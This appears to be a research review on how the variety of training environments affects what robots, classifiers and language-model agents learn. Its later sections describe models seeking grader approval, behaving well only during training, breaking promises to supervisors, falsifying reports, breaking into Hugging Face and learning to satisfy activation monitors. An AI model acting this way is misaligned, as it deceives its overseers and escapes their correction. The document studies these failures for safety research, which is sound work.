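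The results were very different when training covered each value but not the pairs. In this case, the robot trained on only four tasks, in which the object, container and button always had the same number. It did well on those four but succeeded in only 0.4% of its attempts at the rest. It had practised every part of the task, but each part of the instruction was perfectly correlated with the others. The theorem about learning D^T tasks from a few examples assumes that the training tasks are chosen at random, which avoids this problem.

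Wang and colleagues then gave this robot one demonstration of each of the 64 tasks, and its success rate on the 60 tasks outside the original four rose to 54.7%. A robot trained from scratch on the same amount of data did much worse. The first robot had apparently already learned to grasp, place and press, but not which part of the instruction should control which action, a failure that resembles goal misgeneralization.

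Pairs matter even more when one choice depends on another. In a second task, the robot places two objects in different containers, but the instruction names only the second container, so the robot has to look ahead in the instruction to place the first object correctly. The researchers kept the number of training tasks at 12 and varied how many pairs of first object and second container those tasks included. With fewer pairs, the robot more often put the first object in the container meant for the second.

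All these robots were simulated and learned from demonstrations generated by a program. In a check with human demonstrations, a robot trained on 9 of 27 tasks succeeded about 12% of the time on those 9 and 13% on the other 18. These rates are too low to show much about generalization.

### Why some learners need fewer combinations

The image classifiers needed more than three-quarters of all combinations, while the robot with buttons needed a quarter. Part of the difference comes from the tests. With two features, any new combination is a new pair, but the robot had already practised every pair and was tested only on new triples.

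This doesn't explain everything, because the same researchers also trained a robot on a simpler task with four objects, four containers and no buttons. The robot did about as well when trained on eight of the 16 object-container pairs as when trained on all of them. Each object and each container appeared in two of those eight pairs on average, which is the number of pairs per value that Uselis and colleagues derive for a perfectly factored representation. The robot's input was already factored, because it received the object and the container as separate symbols, whereas an image classifier has to learn that colour and shape are separate.

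Factors also differ in how independently they affect the right action. A table's height and a fork's position both affect how a robot should reach, while the table's texture changes what the robot sees but hardly affects how it should move. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the robot succeeded in only 2 of 9 trials with new combinations of table height and fork position, compared with 8 of 9 with new combinations of fork type and table texture. A designer might therefore cover physical factors more thoroughly than visual ones.

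Pretraining helps if it teaches the learner to separate the relevant factors. Earlier robot demonstrations did this for the fork task, but two pretrained vision networks did not. The robot succeeded in 15 of 27 trials when it learned from the earlier demonstrations, compared with 2 of 27 and 0 of 27 when it used the frozen vision networks.

Better-chosen combinations might reduce the need for pretraining. A standard design called an orthogonal array covers every pair of values of five four-valued factors in 16 combinations, the same number that L and Stair used for the fork task. It would take more work to set up than Stair, with 65 changes in total instead of 20, because each new combination changes four of the five factors. Complete would need 1,024 combinations. Gao and colleagues did not test an orthogonal array.

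The robots also had the advantage of being given instructions or goal images that specified the task, so the training data only had to teach them to follow these in new combinations. An agent in CoinRun has to learn its goal from reward alone, and none of these experiments shows that pairwise coverage would be enough for that.

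## Evidence from robots and language-model agents

A game's generator produces a new level from a new seed with almost no work. Someone has to take equipment to a new room before a robot can use it, and someone has to write and test new software before a language-model agent can work in it. Nie, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Teach and Grow*, point out that language models could learn from text that people had already written for other purposes, while robot data doesn't exist until someone runs a robot or a simulator. They add that physical conditions such as an object's position, the camera angle and clutter "multiply rather than add", so covering each condition doesn't cover the combinations. Experiments in real rooms suggest that a robot needs far fewer than all the combinations, which would be too many to collect.

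### How much another room helps

Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, collected over 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers, trained policies on them, and ran more than 15,000 trials on a real robot. In one of the two main tasks, the robot pours from a bottle into a mug and then puts the bottle on a coaster. In the other, it puts a computer mouse on a mouse pad. Testers who didn't know which policy was running gave up to three points for each step, and the researchers converted the totals to a scale from 0 to 1.

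When each training environment contained one bottle and one mug, a robot's pouring score in new environments rose from 0.14 with one training environment to 0.74 with sixteen, according to *HubEgo-100K* (Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues, 2026), a dataset paper that reviews this research. With sixteen environments, using four sets of objects in each did no better (0.73). More demonstrations in the same environments also soon stopped helping. With sixteen environments, the robot scored 0.76 after 200 demonstrations and 0.73 after 6,400.

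In another experiment, each training environment had its own objects, and the researchers tested up to 32 of these environment-object pairs. The gap between the robot's score and a perfect score shrank roughly in proportion to n^(−a), where n is the number of pairs, so halving the gap requires 2^(1/a) times as many pairs. Fitting the published scores gives an a of about 0.68 for the mouse task, or 2.8 times as many pairs per halving, and about 0.58 for pouring, or 3.3 times as many. The table extends both fits well beyond the 32 pairs tested.

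| Gap to a perfect score | Pairs needed, mouse task | Pairs needed, pouring |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 57 | 88 |
| 0.04 | 157 | 292 |
| 0.02 | 432 | 966 |
| 0.01 | 1,191 | about 3,200 |

The 1,191 pairs match Lin and colleagues' own forecast. At their recommended 50 demonstrations per pair, that many pairs would require about 60,000 demonstrations, more than they collected in the whole study. The forecast could be wrong in either direction, since it extrapolates from only six points. In the mouse task, the gap had already fallen to 0.08 with 32 pairs, while the fitted curve doesn't reach that level until 57. But the curve also assumes that the gap can shrink to zero, and more rooms may not fix every kind of error.

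Moderate reliability took much less data. With 32 pairs and 50 demonstrations of each, robots succeeded in 85% to 92.5% of trials in new environments, depending on the task. That range includes two further tasks, folding towels and unplugging chargers, for which four people collected all the data in one afternoon. These figures are averages across eight test environments, and in one of them pouring succeeded only 40% of the time. Performance also depended on pretraining. On pouring, a policy that started from the pretrained vision network DINOv2 scored 0.90, while one whose vision network was trained from scratch scored 0.03.

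Counting combinations helps explain why only 32 rooms can work so well. Suppose rooms differ in ten two-valued factors that vary independently. There are 1,024 possible rooms, but 32 random ones have about a 98% chance of including every combination of values for every pair of factors. On average, they would miss only about 13 of the 960 combinations of values for three factors. Real rooms differ in many more than ten ways, and their features don't vary independently. A room with a stove, for example, usually has tiles and bright lighting. Nobody knows how many features were correlated with the right action in these rooms, so the experiment can't show how the number of rooms a robot needs grows with the number of features.

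The scores also don't show which goal the robot learned. In the pouring task, the red coaster was about 10 cm to the right of the mug in every environment. In both new and familiar rooms, a robot that had learned to put the bottle on the coaster would score about the same as one that had learned to put it 10 cm to the right of the mug. As with the coin in default CoinRun, adding more rooms wouldn't separate the two goals unless the coaster was also moved relative to the mug.

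### From 3 homes to 104

Black and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, tested a two-armed robot on wheels that tidies kitchens and bedrooms. They trained versions of its model on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, and gave each version the same number of distinct training samples so that only the variety of locations changed. They then tested the robot in mock homes it had never seen, where it had to put dishes in a sink, put items in a drawer, put away laundry and make a bed.

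Average performance generally improved with the number of locations. The version trained on 104 locations did about as well as one trained on data from the test homes themselves, so by that point, not having seen a home before made little difference to the robot's performance.

A robot with no other experience might need more than 104 homes. All the versions in the main comparison had first learned from other robots' data, which included stationary arms in many other homes, so even the "3 locations" version had learned from far more than three homes. Without this first stage, the 104-location version did much worse, and so did the version trained on the test homes.

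In a second experiment, the robot had to pick up whichever object a command named from a kitchen counter. The researchers separately recorded how often it chose the named object and how often it put that object in the right place. This distinguishes a robot that skilfully moves the wrong object from one that fumbles the right one, whereas an overall success rate counts both as failures. Both rates rose with the number of locations, and they rose faster for familiar kinds of object than for unfamiliar ones. Few robot studies check for mistakes about the goal, though this test covers only one kind.

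In most of the other robot experiments reviewed by Amirian and colleagues, variety mattered more than volume. In one, removing a quarter of the tasks but only 3% of the data hurt generalization as much as cutting the dataset by up to 49%. An exception is a study of a model trained on robot data and videos of people's daily lives. With the number of clips fixed at 200,000, more varied scenes, objects or interactions alone brought no consistent benefit. Amirian and colleagues work for Hub Labs, a company that collects varied video for training robots, so they have an interest in concluding that variety matters.

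### Finding the factor that needs more data

A designer who can't afford to vary everything has to decide what to vary next. Zha, Badithela and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves*, estimate this from demonstrations that the designer already has. Each demonstration changes at most one factor, such as the table's height, the lighting or the camera's position. For each factor, the method works as follows:

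1. Remove all the demonstrations that vary this factor.
2. Put them back in stages, training and testing a new policy at each stage. Four stages are often enough.
3. Fit a power law to the results.
4. Extend the curve to predict how much further demonstrations of this factor would help.

The designer then collects more data on the factor, or pair of factors, with the largest predicted gain. In five simulated tasks, 100 extra demonstrations chosen this way brought the average success rate to 66.9%. Dividing them equally among the factors, as in the L design from the fork experiment, gave 55.4%. Using them all on the factor where the robot did worst gave 58.5%. The worst factor isn't always the best target, because the robot may do badly there for reasons more data won't fix, and because data on one factor can also improve performance on others. In real-world tasks, the method improved success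 rates by up to 26% over existing strategies.

Drawing the curves requires no new demonstrations, but it requires many training runs and tests. Eight factors need 8 curves if each factor has its own, 4 if the designer groups the factors into fixed pairs, and 28 if every possible pair gets a curve. With 100 factors, those numbers become 100, 50 and 4,950. Zha and colleagues tested each simulated policy about 4,000 times but each real-world policy about 15 times, so chance could strongly affect the real-world results. They also tried replacing real-world tests with a comparison of the policy's internal representations, which guided data collection almost as well.

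The method can only rank factors that someone has listed, and it ranks them by their effect on success in the test environments. If the coaster is always 10 cm to the right of the mug in the tests too, demonstrations with the coaster elsewhere won't raise the score. The curve for the coaster's position would be flat, and the designer would conclude that the demonstrations didn't need to vary it.

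### How a new source can add a correlation

A new room or hospital can break old correlations but also create new ones. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained networks to detect disease in chest X-rays from four collections, which they treated as four hospitals. They compared networks trained on images from one hospital with networks trained on images from that hospital and a second one, and tested both on images from both hospitals. Nine labels, such as pneumonia, and twelve ways to choose a first and second hospital gave 108 comparisons.

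For each network, the researchers divided the test images into four groups, the healthy and diseased images from each hospital, and reported the accuracy for the worst group. Adding the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 comparisons (43%), even though the extra data came from a hospital included in the test.

The problem arises because disease rates differ between hospitals. Pneumonia appears in 6.82% of images in the MIMIC collection, compared with 1.31% in the NIH collection. When the two are pooled, MIMIC supplies about 92% of the images with pneumonia but only 67% of those without. Anything that identifies the hospital therefore helps to predict pneumonia in the pooled data, although it is useless within either hospital. Networks can easily detect such signs. One network could tell which of two pairs of collections an image came from with 99.6% accuracy, using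 a patch of 8 × 8 pixels at the image's centre.

A short calculation shows when pooling creates a correlation. Suppose a fraction w of the data comes from the first source. A feature has frequency f₁ in the first source and f₂ in the second, and the label has frequencies y₁ and y₂. If the feature and the label are independent within each source, their covariance in the pooled data is

w(1 − w)(f₁ − f₂)(y₁ − y₂).

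Pooling data from two sources is harmless if either the feature or the label is equally common in both. If the label's frequency differs, every feature whose frequency also differs becomes correlated with it. A new scanner, a different image border and an unfamiliar font can all become proxies for disease at once, and they also become correlated with one another.

Compton and colleagues also checked whether the networks used this shortcut. A network that predicts "disease" at the hospital with more disease should become more accurate on that hospital's diseased images and the other hospital's healthy ones, and less accurate on the remaining two groups. This happened in 37 of the 47 cases where the second hospital hurt. For most diseases, adding a hospital did more damage when its disease rate was lower than the first hospital's. The difficulty of the diagnosis also seemed to matter. A second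 hospital almost always helped with an enlarged heart but seldom with pneumonia, which is harder to see, perhaps because recognizing the hospital helps a network more when the medical evidence is weak.

One remedy is to make y₁ and y₂ equal by discarding healthy images from the hospital with less disease. This improved the worst group's accuracy in 45 of the 47 cases, but two balanced hospitals did better than one alone in only 33 of them. Balancing made results worse in 26 of the 61 cases where the second hospital had already helped, probably because it discarded useful data.

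### Robots that recognize the dataset

The same thing can happen when researchers pool robot data from many laboratories. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) examined 27 parts of Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot recordings. Each part has its own laboratories, robots and camera positions. The parts have little internal variety and hardly overlap visually, so a robot can identify from the background which part a scene resembles. When told to put a spoon on a towel, all three policies trained on the collection consistently picked up a can of Coke instead, a task that appears only in a different part of the data.

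Xing and colleagues measure the strength of such a shortcut by how much the irrelevant features, such as the viewpoint, reveal about the relevant ones, such as the task. For two equally large parts with no viewpoints or tasks in common, their measure is 4/(C + 4), where C is the total variety within the parts, in bits. If each part has one viewpoint and one task, C is 0 and the measure is 1, meaning the viewpoint identifies the task exactly. If each part has four equally common viewpoints and four equally common tasks, C is 8 and the measure falls to 1/3. The viewpoint still identifies the part, but the task could be any of the four in that part. Variety within the parts therefore weakens the shortcut without removing it.

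Overlap between the parts can remove the correlation. The derived upper limit on the measure falls as the parts share more viewpoints and tasks. But sharing values isn't always enough. Both hospitals have healthy and diseased patients, but the correlation still arises because the proportions differ.

In simulations, the researchers built training sets from two parts, each with its own range of viewpoints and its own object positions, then tested robots with each part's viewpoints paired with the other's object positions. When the viewpoint ranges were narrow and far apart, the robots relied entirely on viewpoint and never succeeded. Widening the ranges or moving them closer together reduced this reliance and eventually produced some successes. But the extra variety has to be independent of the task. When the researchers increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten by giving each task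 its own viewpoint, one model's success rate on the swapped combinations fell to zero.

They then tested a real robot arm controlled by π0, a model pretrained on large robot datasets. They trained it further on one instruction filmed from viewpoint A and another filmed from viewpoint B. When they swapped the viewpoints, the robot succeeded 20% of the time and often carried out the instruction paired with that viewpoint in training. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, eliminated this mistake and raised the success rate to 75%. Using model-generated images of each scene from the other viewpoint raised the rate from 20% to 55% without new recordings.

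The original correlation remained after the third object was added, since the first two instructions still had one viewpoint each. The robot could have learned to follow the viewpoint except when the instruction mentioned the third object, but it apparently learned the simpler rule of always following the instruction. A designer may therefore not need to film every task from every viewpoint, if the intended rule is the simpler one.

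Two sources are the worst case for accidental correlations, because any two features that differ between them differ together. With more sources, these correlations tend to shrink. If the frequencies of a feature and a label vary independently from source to source, the typical correlation between them across E sources is about 1/√(E − 1), which is 1 for two sources, 0.5 for five and 0.1 for 101. The number of sources needed to keep the label's correlation with each of k features below a fixed level grows only with the logarithm of k, for the same reason as the number of levels needed to rule out k proxies. This may be one reason why adding a second hospital often hurt while going from 3 homes to 104 helped. Adding sources doesn't remove correlations between features that vary together for a reason. If hospitals with sicker patients also use more portable scanners, the correlation will remain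 however many hospitals are included.

### Environments for language-model agents

Language-model agents can train in environments that are entirely software. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) built 400 of them to train models to reason. Each is a program that generates problems of adjustable difficulty, such as sorting a list or completing a Sudoku, and checks the answers. A single environment can supply unlimited problems, so the researchers could add environments without adding data.

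Each of four models was trained on sets of 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments, with each larger set containing the smaller ones, and tested on 2,500 problems from 50 other environments. All four models did better with each larger set. In CoinRun terms, training on unlimited levels from one environment did not replace training on more environments.

The test environments were a random selection from the same 400, so the same team designed both the training and test problems. But the benefit extended to standard tests of mathematics, programming and logic. A small model that had stopped improving on its original training problems gained an average of 3.37 percentage points on six such tests after training on all 400 environments. When it was trained further on the original problems instead, it gained 0.49 points and used over three times as much computation.

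How an environment sets the difficulty of its problems also matters. Zeng and colleagues made the problems in each environment harder as the model improved. All four models did worse with the same 256 environments and a fixed range of difficulty.

*EnvFactory* (Xu, Wang et al., 2026) trained agents to use software tools in areas such as travel, finance and office work. The agents' scores on tasks with several rounds of conversation rose as the number of environments increased from 50 to 75 to 85. The paper describes the smaller gain from 75 to 85 as diminishing returns, but that step added only 10 environments, compared with 25 in the first step, so its gain would have been smaller even if every environment had helped equally. The much larger *Agent-World* experiment gives better evidence that the returns diminish.

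The number of environments is also a poor guide to performance when different teams designed them. The table compares three versions of the same 4-billion-parameter model, each trained on a different team's environments. The score is the average over four tests of tool use, and the model scored 24.1 before this training.

| Environments from | Number of environments | Training tasks | Average score |
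|---|---|---|---|
| EnvFactory | 85 | 2,575 | 30.8 |
| EnvScaler | 191 | 11,572 | 29.6 |
| AWM | 526 | 3,315 | 25.5 |

The table shows that the number of environments can be a misleading measure of diversity, since five hundred environments may repeat a few patterns while eighty-five may differ in ways that matter more. It doesn't show that fewer environments are better, because the three teams also used different training methods and wrote different kinds of task.

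Like the robot experiments, the language-model agent experiments measure whether agents complete tasks, not which of several correlated features they relied on. Nobody has counted those features either. A designer can list the tools in a simulated travel agency, but not every regularity in its wording, database and menu order.

### What an environment costs

For robots, the effort of collecting data in new environments depends heavily on the equipment. According to Amirian and colleagues, 50 people took 12 months to record the robot dataset DROID in 564 scenes, or about one new scene per person per month. The four people with hand-held grippers recorded 64 environment-object pairs in an afternoon, 32 for each of two tasks. The comparison isn't quite fair, because DROID's collectors worked with a full robot, but it shows how much effort lighter equipment can save. Head-mounted phones make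 it easier still to record in new places. The *HubEgo-100K* dataset contains video from 15,548 workplaces and homes, recorded by 12,227 people during their own work. However, such video shows what human hands did without providing the commands that would make a robot do the same.

Another option is to collect less robot data. Nie and colleagues built a system in which a general-purpose model, GPT-6 Astra, controls a robot through software tools and learns a new task from a few demonstrations without further training. The system succeeded in 99.9% of trials on a standard set of simulated tasks, and in 92.4% when the researchers varied conditions such as the scene's appearance. A system like this gets its goal from the instruction and the model's existing knowledge, so any proxies it follows would have to come mainly from the model's training.

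Prices for individual software environments are hard to find. Zeng and colleagues, most of them at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, wrote all 400 of theirs by hand and call the effort substantial, but don't give a price. They cite the cost of a rival dataset of about 103,000 mathematics problems, which took $138,000 and 127,000 GPU-hours to build, or about $1.34 and 1.2 GPU-hours per problem. An environment that generates its own problems avoids this cost for every problem after the first, so nearly all the expense is in designing new environments.

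It is less clear whether AI can take over that design work. Zeng and colleagues asked leading models to write environments and found that quality was hard to maintain without human help. The instructions could be ambiguous, the generators could produce invalid or repetitive problems, and the checking programs could misjudge unusual answers. The models also struggled to invent problems that are hard to solve but easy to check, which are especially useful for training.

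Xu and colleagues automated the whole process of building environments with three AI agents. One searches the internet for real services to imitate and looks for gaps in the existing collection. Another writes a database and the tools that work with it. The third tests the result and sends back error reports until everything works or a limit on revisions is reached. This produced 85 working environments with 842 tools. The method replaces human programming with computation, but the researchers compare how well the trained agents perform, not how much money the automation saves.

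Automatic generation makes it easier to add environments, but not necessarily to break correlations. The testing agent checks that the tools run and that the database changes as it should, but not whether some irrelevant detail always accompanies the right answer. The same three agents built all 85 environments. If the one that writes the code always lists the correct option first, or always gives the important record the lowest number, that pattern will appear in every environment, however many it builds.

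## Correlations present in every training environment

Some correlations come from training itself, so editing the environments cannot remove them. Shuffling the options can stop the correct one from always appearing first, but every training episode still ends with a score from a *grader*, the process that assigns the reward, so well-rewarded behaviour always comes with the grader's approval. These episodes also all take place during training, unlike those after deployment. An agent could therefore learn to seek approval, or to behave as intended only during training, and still earn full reward in any number of environments.

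### Why no level refutes these proxies

The reward is whatever the grader gives, so an agent that competently seeks the grader's approval earns the maximum possible reward in every level. This proxy has no disambiguating levels, so α is zero and no number of levels is enough.

Suppose an agent must write a program that sorts names, and the grader runs twenty tests on it. If all the tests are correct, an agent whose goal is to sort names and an agent whose goal is to pass tests both score 20. If one test has the wrong order for accented names, the first agent scores 19 and the second still scores 20. The faulty test distinguishes the two goals, but it gives the higher reward to the agent that aims to pass tests. Selecting levels by regret doesn't help, because that agent already gets the highest possible reward and so has no regret.

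A proxy tied to the training context resembles Goodman's hypothesis about emeralds. No training level can test the second half of the rule "behave as intended during training and pursue something else afterwards." To follow this rule, the agent must recognize training from some cue, such as the absence of real customers, and it may often guess wrong. OpenAI uses the word *metagaming* for reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside a scenario's story. It notes that models may use "training" and "evaluation" somewhat interchangeably.

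Reward may not be the only such target. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is plausible because the goal is simple and requires no unnecessary instrumental reasoning, and that various related goals are plausible for the same two reasons.

### A theorem about honest answers

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for systems that answer questions. Developers want an agent that reports its own beliefs, including beliefs about *latent* variables, which the developers can't observe. In one example, an agent reads reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and answers questions about the weather. Nobody measures sunshine. The agent can infer it from the other measurements, but the developers can't check its answers about sunshine.

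Friedl and colleagues draw such situations as causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects and separate nodes stand for the agent's decision and its reward. No arrow runs from sunshine to the reward, because developers can only reward what they observe. An agent is *robustly capable* if it acts optimally no matter how the distributions in its environment shift. For example, suppose the agent learns that the wind gauge is stuck on "no wind". If its reward depends on another station's readings, a robustly capable agent stops repeating the faulty report and infers the wind from the other measurements.

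The theorem applies to any training strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents. Such a strategy may produce an agent that simulates the evaluation, rather than an honest agent, even if every evaluation in training is correct.

In the weather example, suppose the developers judge answers about sunshine by the reported temperature and rainfall, and are right every time in training. An agent that reports its beliefs and an agent that predicts the developers' verdict give the same answers, so they earn the same reward. Later, somebody puts a heater beside the thermometer. The honest agent works this out and answers that the day is cloudy. The other agent answers that it is sunny, because the developers would conclude that from the report. Both agents are competent, but the second has learned the wrong goal. Training on more reports that the developers judge correctly would not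 have distinguished the two agents.

The theorem applies only to training that depends solely on the agent's behaviour, so it may not cover methods that examine the network's internal workings. It also rules out only certainty, and an agent trained on behaviour alone might still turn out honest because of its inductive bias. Better instruments can reduce the number of latent variables. Astronomers inferred Neptune's position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle observed the planet through a telescope in 1846. But Friedl and colleagues doubt that developers will ever be able to observe every fact they care about.

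### Later versions of o3 sided more with the grader

Testing whether a model seeks approval requires making the grader's wishes conflict with someone else's. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this by changing what models believed about their graders. They mostly used harmless choices of programming style, such as whether to build a list with an explicit loop or with a compact expression called a comprehension.

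One copy of a model was trained on invented articles, memos and papers in which the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops. A second copy was trained on documents with the preferences reversed. Each copy was trained on about 20 million tokens (word fragments). The documents described only what each party prefers, not how other models behave, because a model might simply imitate such behavior.

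The *grader gap* is the share of programs from the first copy that contain comprehensions, minus the same share for the second copy. A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points, one that always follows users has a gap of −100, and one that ignores both has a gap of zero.

The documents had to set two parties in conflict, because in earlier tests with documents about only one party, models inferred that other parties shared that party's preference. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured comprehensions, and reasoned that the leadership must endorse EU law. With two opposed parties, the method worked on three models that the researchers had trained to please users, the grader and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, each model's gaps favoured the party it had been trained to please.

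The researchers then tested checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training. These came from a capabilities-focused training run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later checkpoints favored the grader's preferences more when these conflicted with EU law or with the preferences of users or OpenAI's leadership. Their choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The strength of the trend varied between tests.

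Another experiment replaced programming style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to complete its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents said the grader rewards completing the task | Documents said the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

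Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break its promise much less often than before, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty in general. This drop complicates the comparison between checkpoints but doesn't explain the late checkpoint's 78-point difference. A shorter account by the same researchers, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports a similar pattern in a test where the model could falsify regulatory reports.

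These checkpoints are not the finished o3, and the tests covered only coding and related agent tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't always produce measurable reward-seeking. The amount and variety of training may matter, but two models are too few to show how.

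Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, takes the stronger view that current models are "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. Meinke, who worked on the o3 experiments, distinguishes this from reward hacking, which is earning high reward through actions the designers didn't intend. A model that could cheat on a test, but refrains because it expects the grader to notice, is seeking reward without hacking it. Meinke also cites an incident in which models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Training had surely never rewarded that action, so Meinke attributes it to a general pursuit of reward. The Olmo result is a reason to doubt that this tendency is universal.

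### How variety can favour a universal proxy

Adding environments weakens proxies that work in only a few of them, which can make the model more likely to learn proxies that work everywhere. Suppose a designer can run a million training episodes, split evenly across environments. A trick that works in only one environment can be reinforced in 100,000 episodes if there are 10 environments, but in only 1,000 if there are 1,000. The strategy of working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced in all million episodes in both cases.

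*Physics of RL* studies this competition in a mathematical toy model and proposes that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. In the model, reward-seeking can start very rare and still dominate after training if the environments are diverse enough. More diversity is needed when reward-seeking is rarer at the start.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces trait selection decomposition, a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. Apollo Research presents these measurements as a shared basis for comparing and testing the mostly qualitative arguments made so far about how traits spread.

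More varied training can also help the intended goal, because "do what the user asked" works in every environment and so has the same advantage over tricks that work in only some of them. But when following the user and seeking the grader's approval earn the same reward, variety doesn't determine which one the model learns. That depends on inductive bias, on how common each strategy was at the start, and on the grader's mistakes, which always favour seeking approval.

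A trait can spread in training even if the grader never rewards it directly. Suppose 40% of a model's answers involve reasoning about the grader. Those answers earn an average reward of 0.7 and the rest earn 0.5, because the reasoning happens to accompany better work. The overall average is 0.58. If each kind of answer becomes more common in proportion to its reward, the share with this reasoning rises to 0.4 × 0.7 / 0.58, or about 48%. This is a simple case of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection.

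*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows the effect in a small simulated learner. The learner was rewarded only for the quality of its actions, but a trait positively correlated with quality became more common and a negatively correlated trait became rarer. A trait that no action displayed couldn't change. This is a problem with proxies tied to the training context, because training can't discourage misbehaviour that an agent saves for afterwards.

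### Correlations in passive data

Another argument concerns models that learn by predicting large, fixed datasets. If an unrecorded cause produces a correlation everywhere, collecting data from more places won't show that the correlation isn't causal. For example, sunny weather makes people more likely to wear shorts and to eat ice cream, so the two are correlated in every town, but handing out shorts wouldn't sell more ice cream.

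The strength of the correlation also depends on how often it is sunny. Suppose 80% of people wear shorts on sunny days and 10% on cloudy days, while 50% eat ice cream on sunny days and 5% on cloudy days, regardless of what they wear. In a town where 80% of days are sunny, about 49% of people in shorts eat ice cream. In a town where 20% of days are sunny, 35% do. A model trained on equal amounts of data from both towns, with no record of the town or the weather, would learn 45%, which is wrong for both towns.

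Critics object that a powerful network can infer the weather from other clues, such as sunscreen sales. Defenders reply that the network can guess at a hidden cause but can't confirm the guess without labels or experiments. Another objection is that people learn most of their science from books instead of their own experiments, and a language model can learn from the same books. Some critics expect larger models to discard accidental correlations, because the true causes explain the data more compactly. A model that begins a new task with mistaken assumptions could correct them through further training, though it might also learn whatever correlations the new data contain.

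The objection about books is persuasive when it comes to knowledge, since text reports the results of many experiments. But knowing the causes doesn't determine which goal a model will pursue. A model that understands the difference between its developers' wishes and its grader's judgments is better able to follow either one. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to increase as models learn more about their own situation.

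### Varying the grader

A designer can vary the grader as a factor by training with many different ones. This rules out proxies that work for only one grader. In one of the o3 examples, a model added irrelevant text-processing code because a hidden grading file checked for it. If other graders ignore or penalize that code, always adding it is no longer a reliable way to earn reward. But an agent that first finds out what the current grader rewards still earns full reward, however many graders are used.

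Misleading clues can sometimes make that strategy fail. When a user asked one late o3 checkpoint for a random odd number, it answered 4 after noticing a stray note about a grader that rewarded even numbers. A designer could include many such notes in training and reward odd numbers. In these levels, a model that obeys any grader the text mentions would lose reward, but one that works out who is really grading would not. Some models already reason this way. Højmark and colleagues describe one that sided with users because it expected graders to reward that, and another that treated a stated grader preference as a trap.

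Planting false beliefs through invented documents might be more convincing than leaving notes, and it works for measurement. But it would undermine itself as a training method, because each reward that contradicts the planted belief is evidence against it.

### Checking real cases

Developers sometimes discover a mistake later, for instance when a program that passed every test fails in use. If they then penalize the faulty work, an agent that aimed only to pass the original tests loses reward. An agent that predicts the final verdict doesn't, but its proxy is closer to the intended goal because it has to account for failures that take months to appear. That proxy still differs from the intended goal wherever nobody will ever discover the mistake. A handful of later discoveries may also have little effect, even if the corrected rewards are reliable. In the maze experiments, agents trained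 on randomly drawn levels needed about 1% to 10% of those levels to be disambiguating.

Developers can do the equivalent for the training context by grading some real work after deployment and continuing to train on it. If they review a random 1% of tasks and the agent can't tell which, an agent that seeks approval has a reason to behave well in all of them. Real use is then no longer a reliable sign that nobody is grading. This works only for tasks that someone could review. A bad grade may not deter an agent that gains control of the review process or takes an action that nobody can reverse.

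### Asking which goal is right

An agent could also identify situations where its candidate goals conflict and ask a person to choose. Armstrong and colleagues' ACE algorithm did something similar in CoinRun. It worked because the two candidate goals visibly differed in the levels it explored.

Having the agent ask a person is less useful when the alternatives are the developers' intention and the grader's approval. A grader can reward asking, so an agent that seeks approval will learn to ask whenever it expects a reward. It will then follow the answer, because the answer tells it what the person is likely to approve of. This produces the intended behaviour under supervision but doesn't show what the agent would do without it. Questioning the agent directly means asking about a latent variable, so the theorem of Friedl and colleagues applies.

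Measurements from inside the network could provide evidence that behaviour doesn't. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's work on its Claude models. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the network's activations detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. Such measurements can help developers choose between models that behave identically. However, if training rewarded a model for passing these checks, the monitor would become part of the grader, and the model could learn to satisfy the monitor too.
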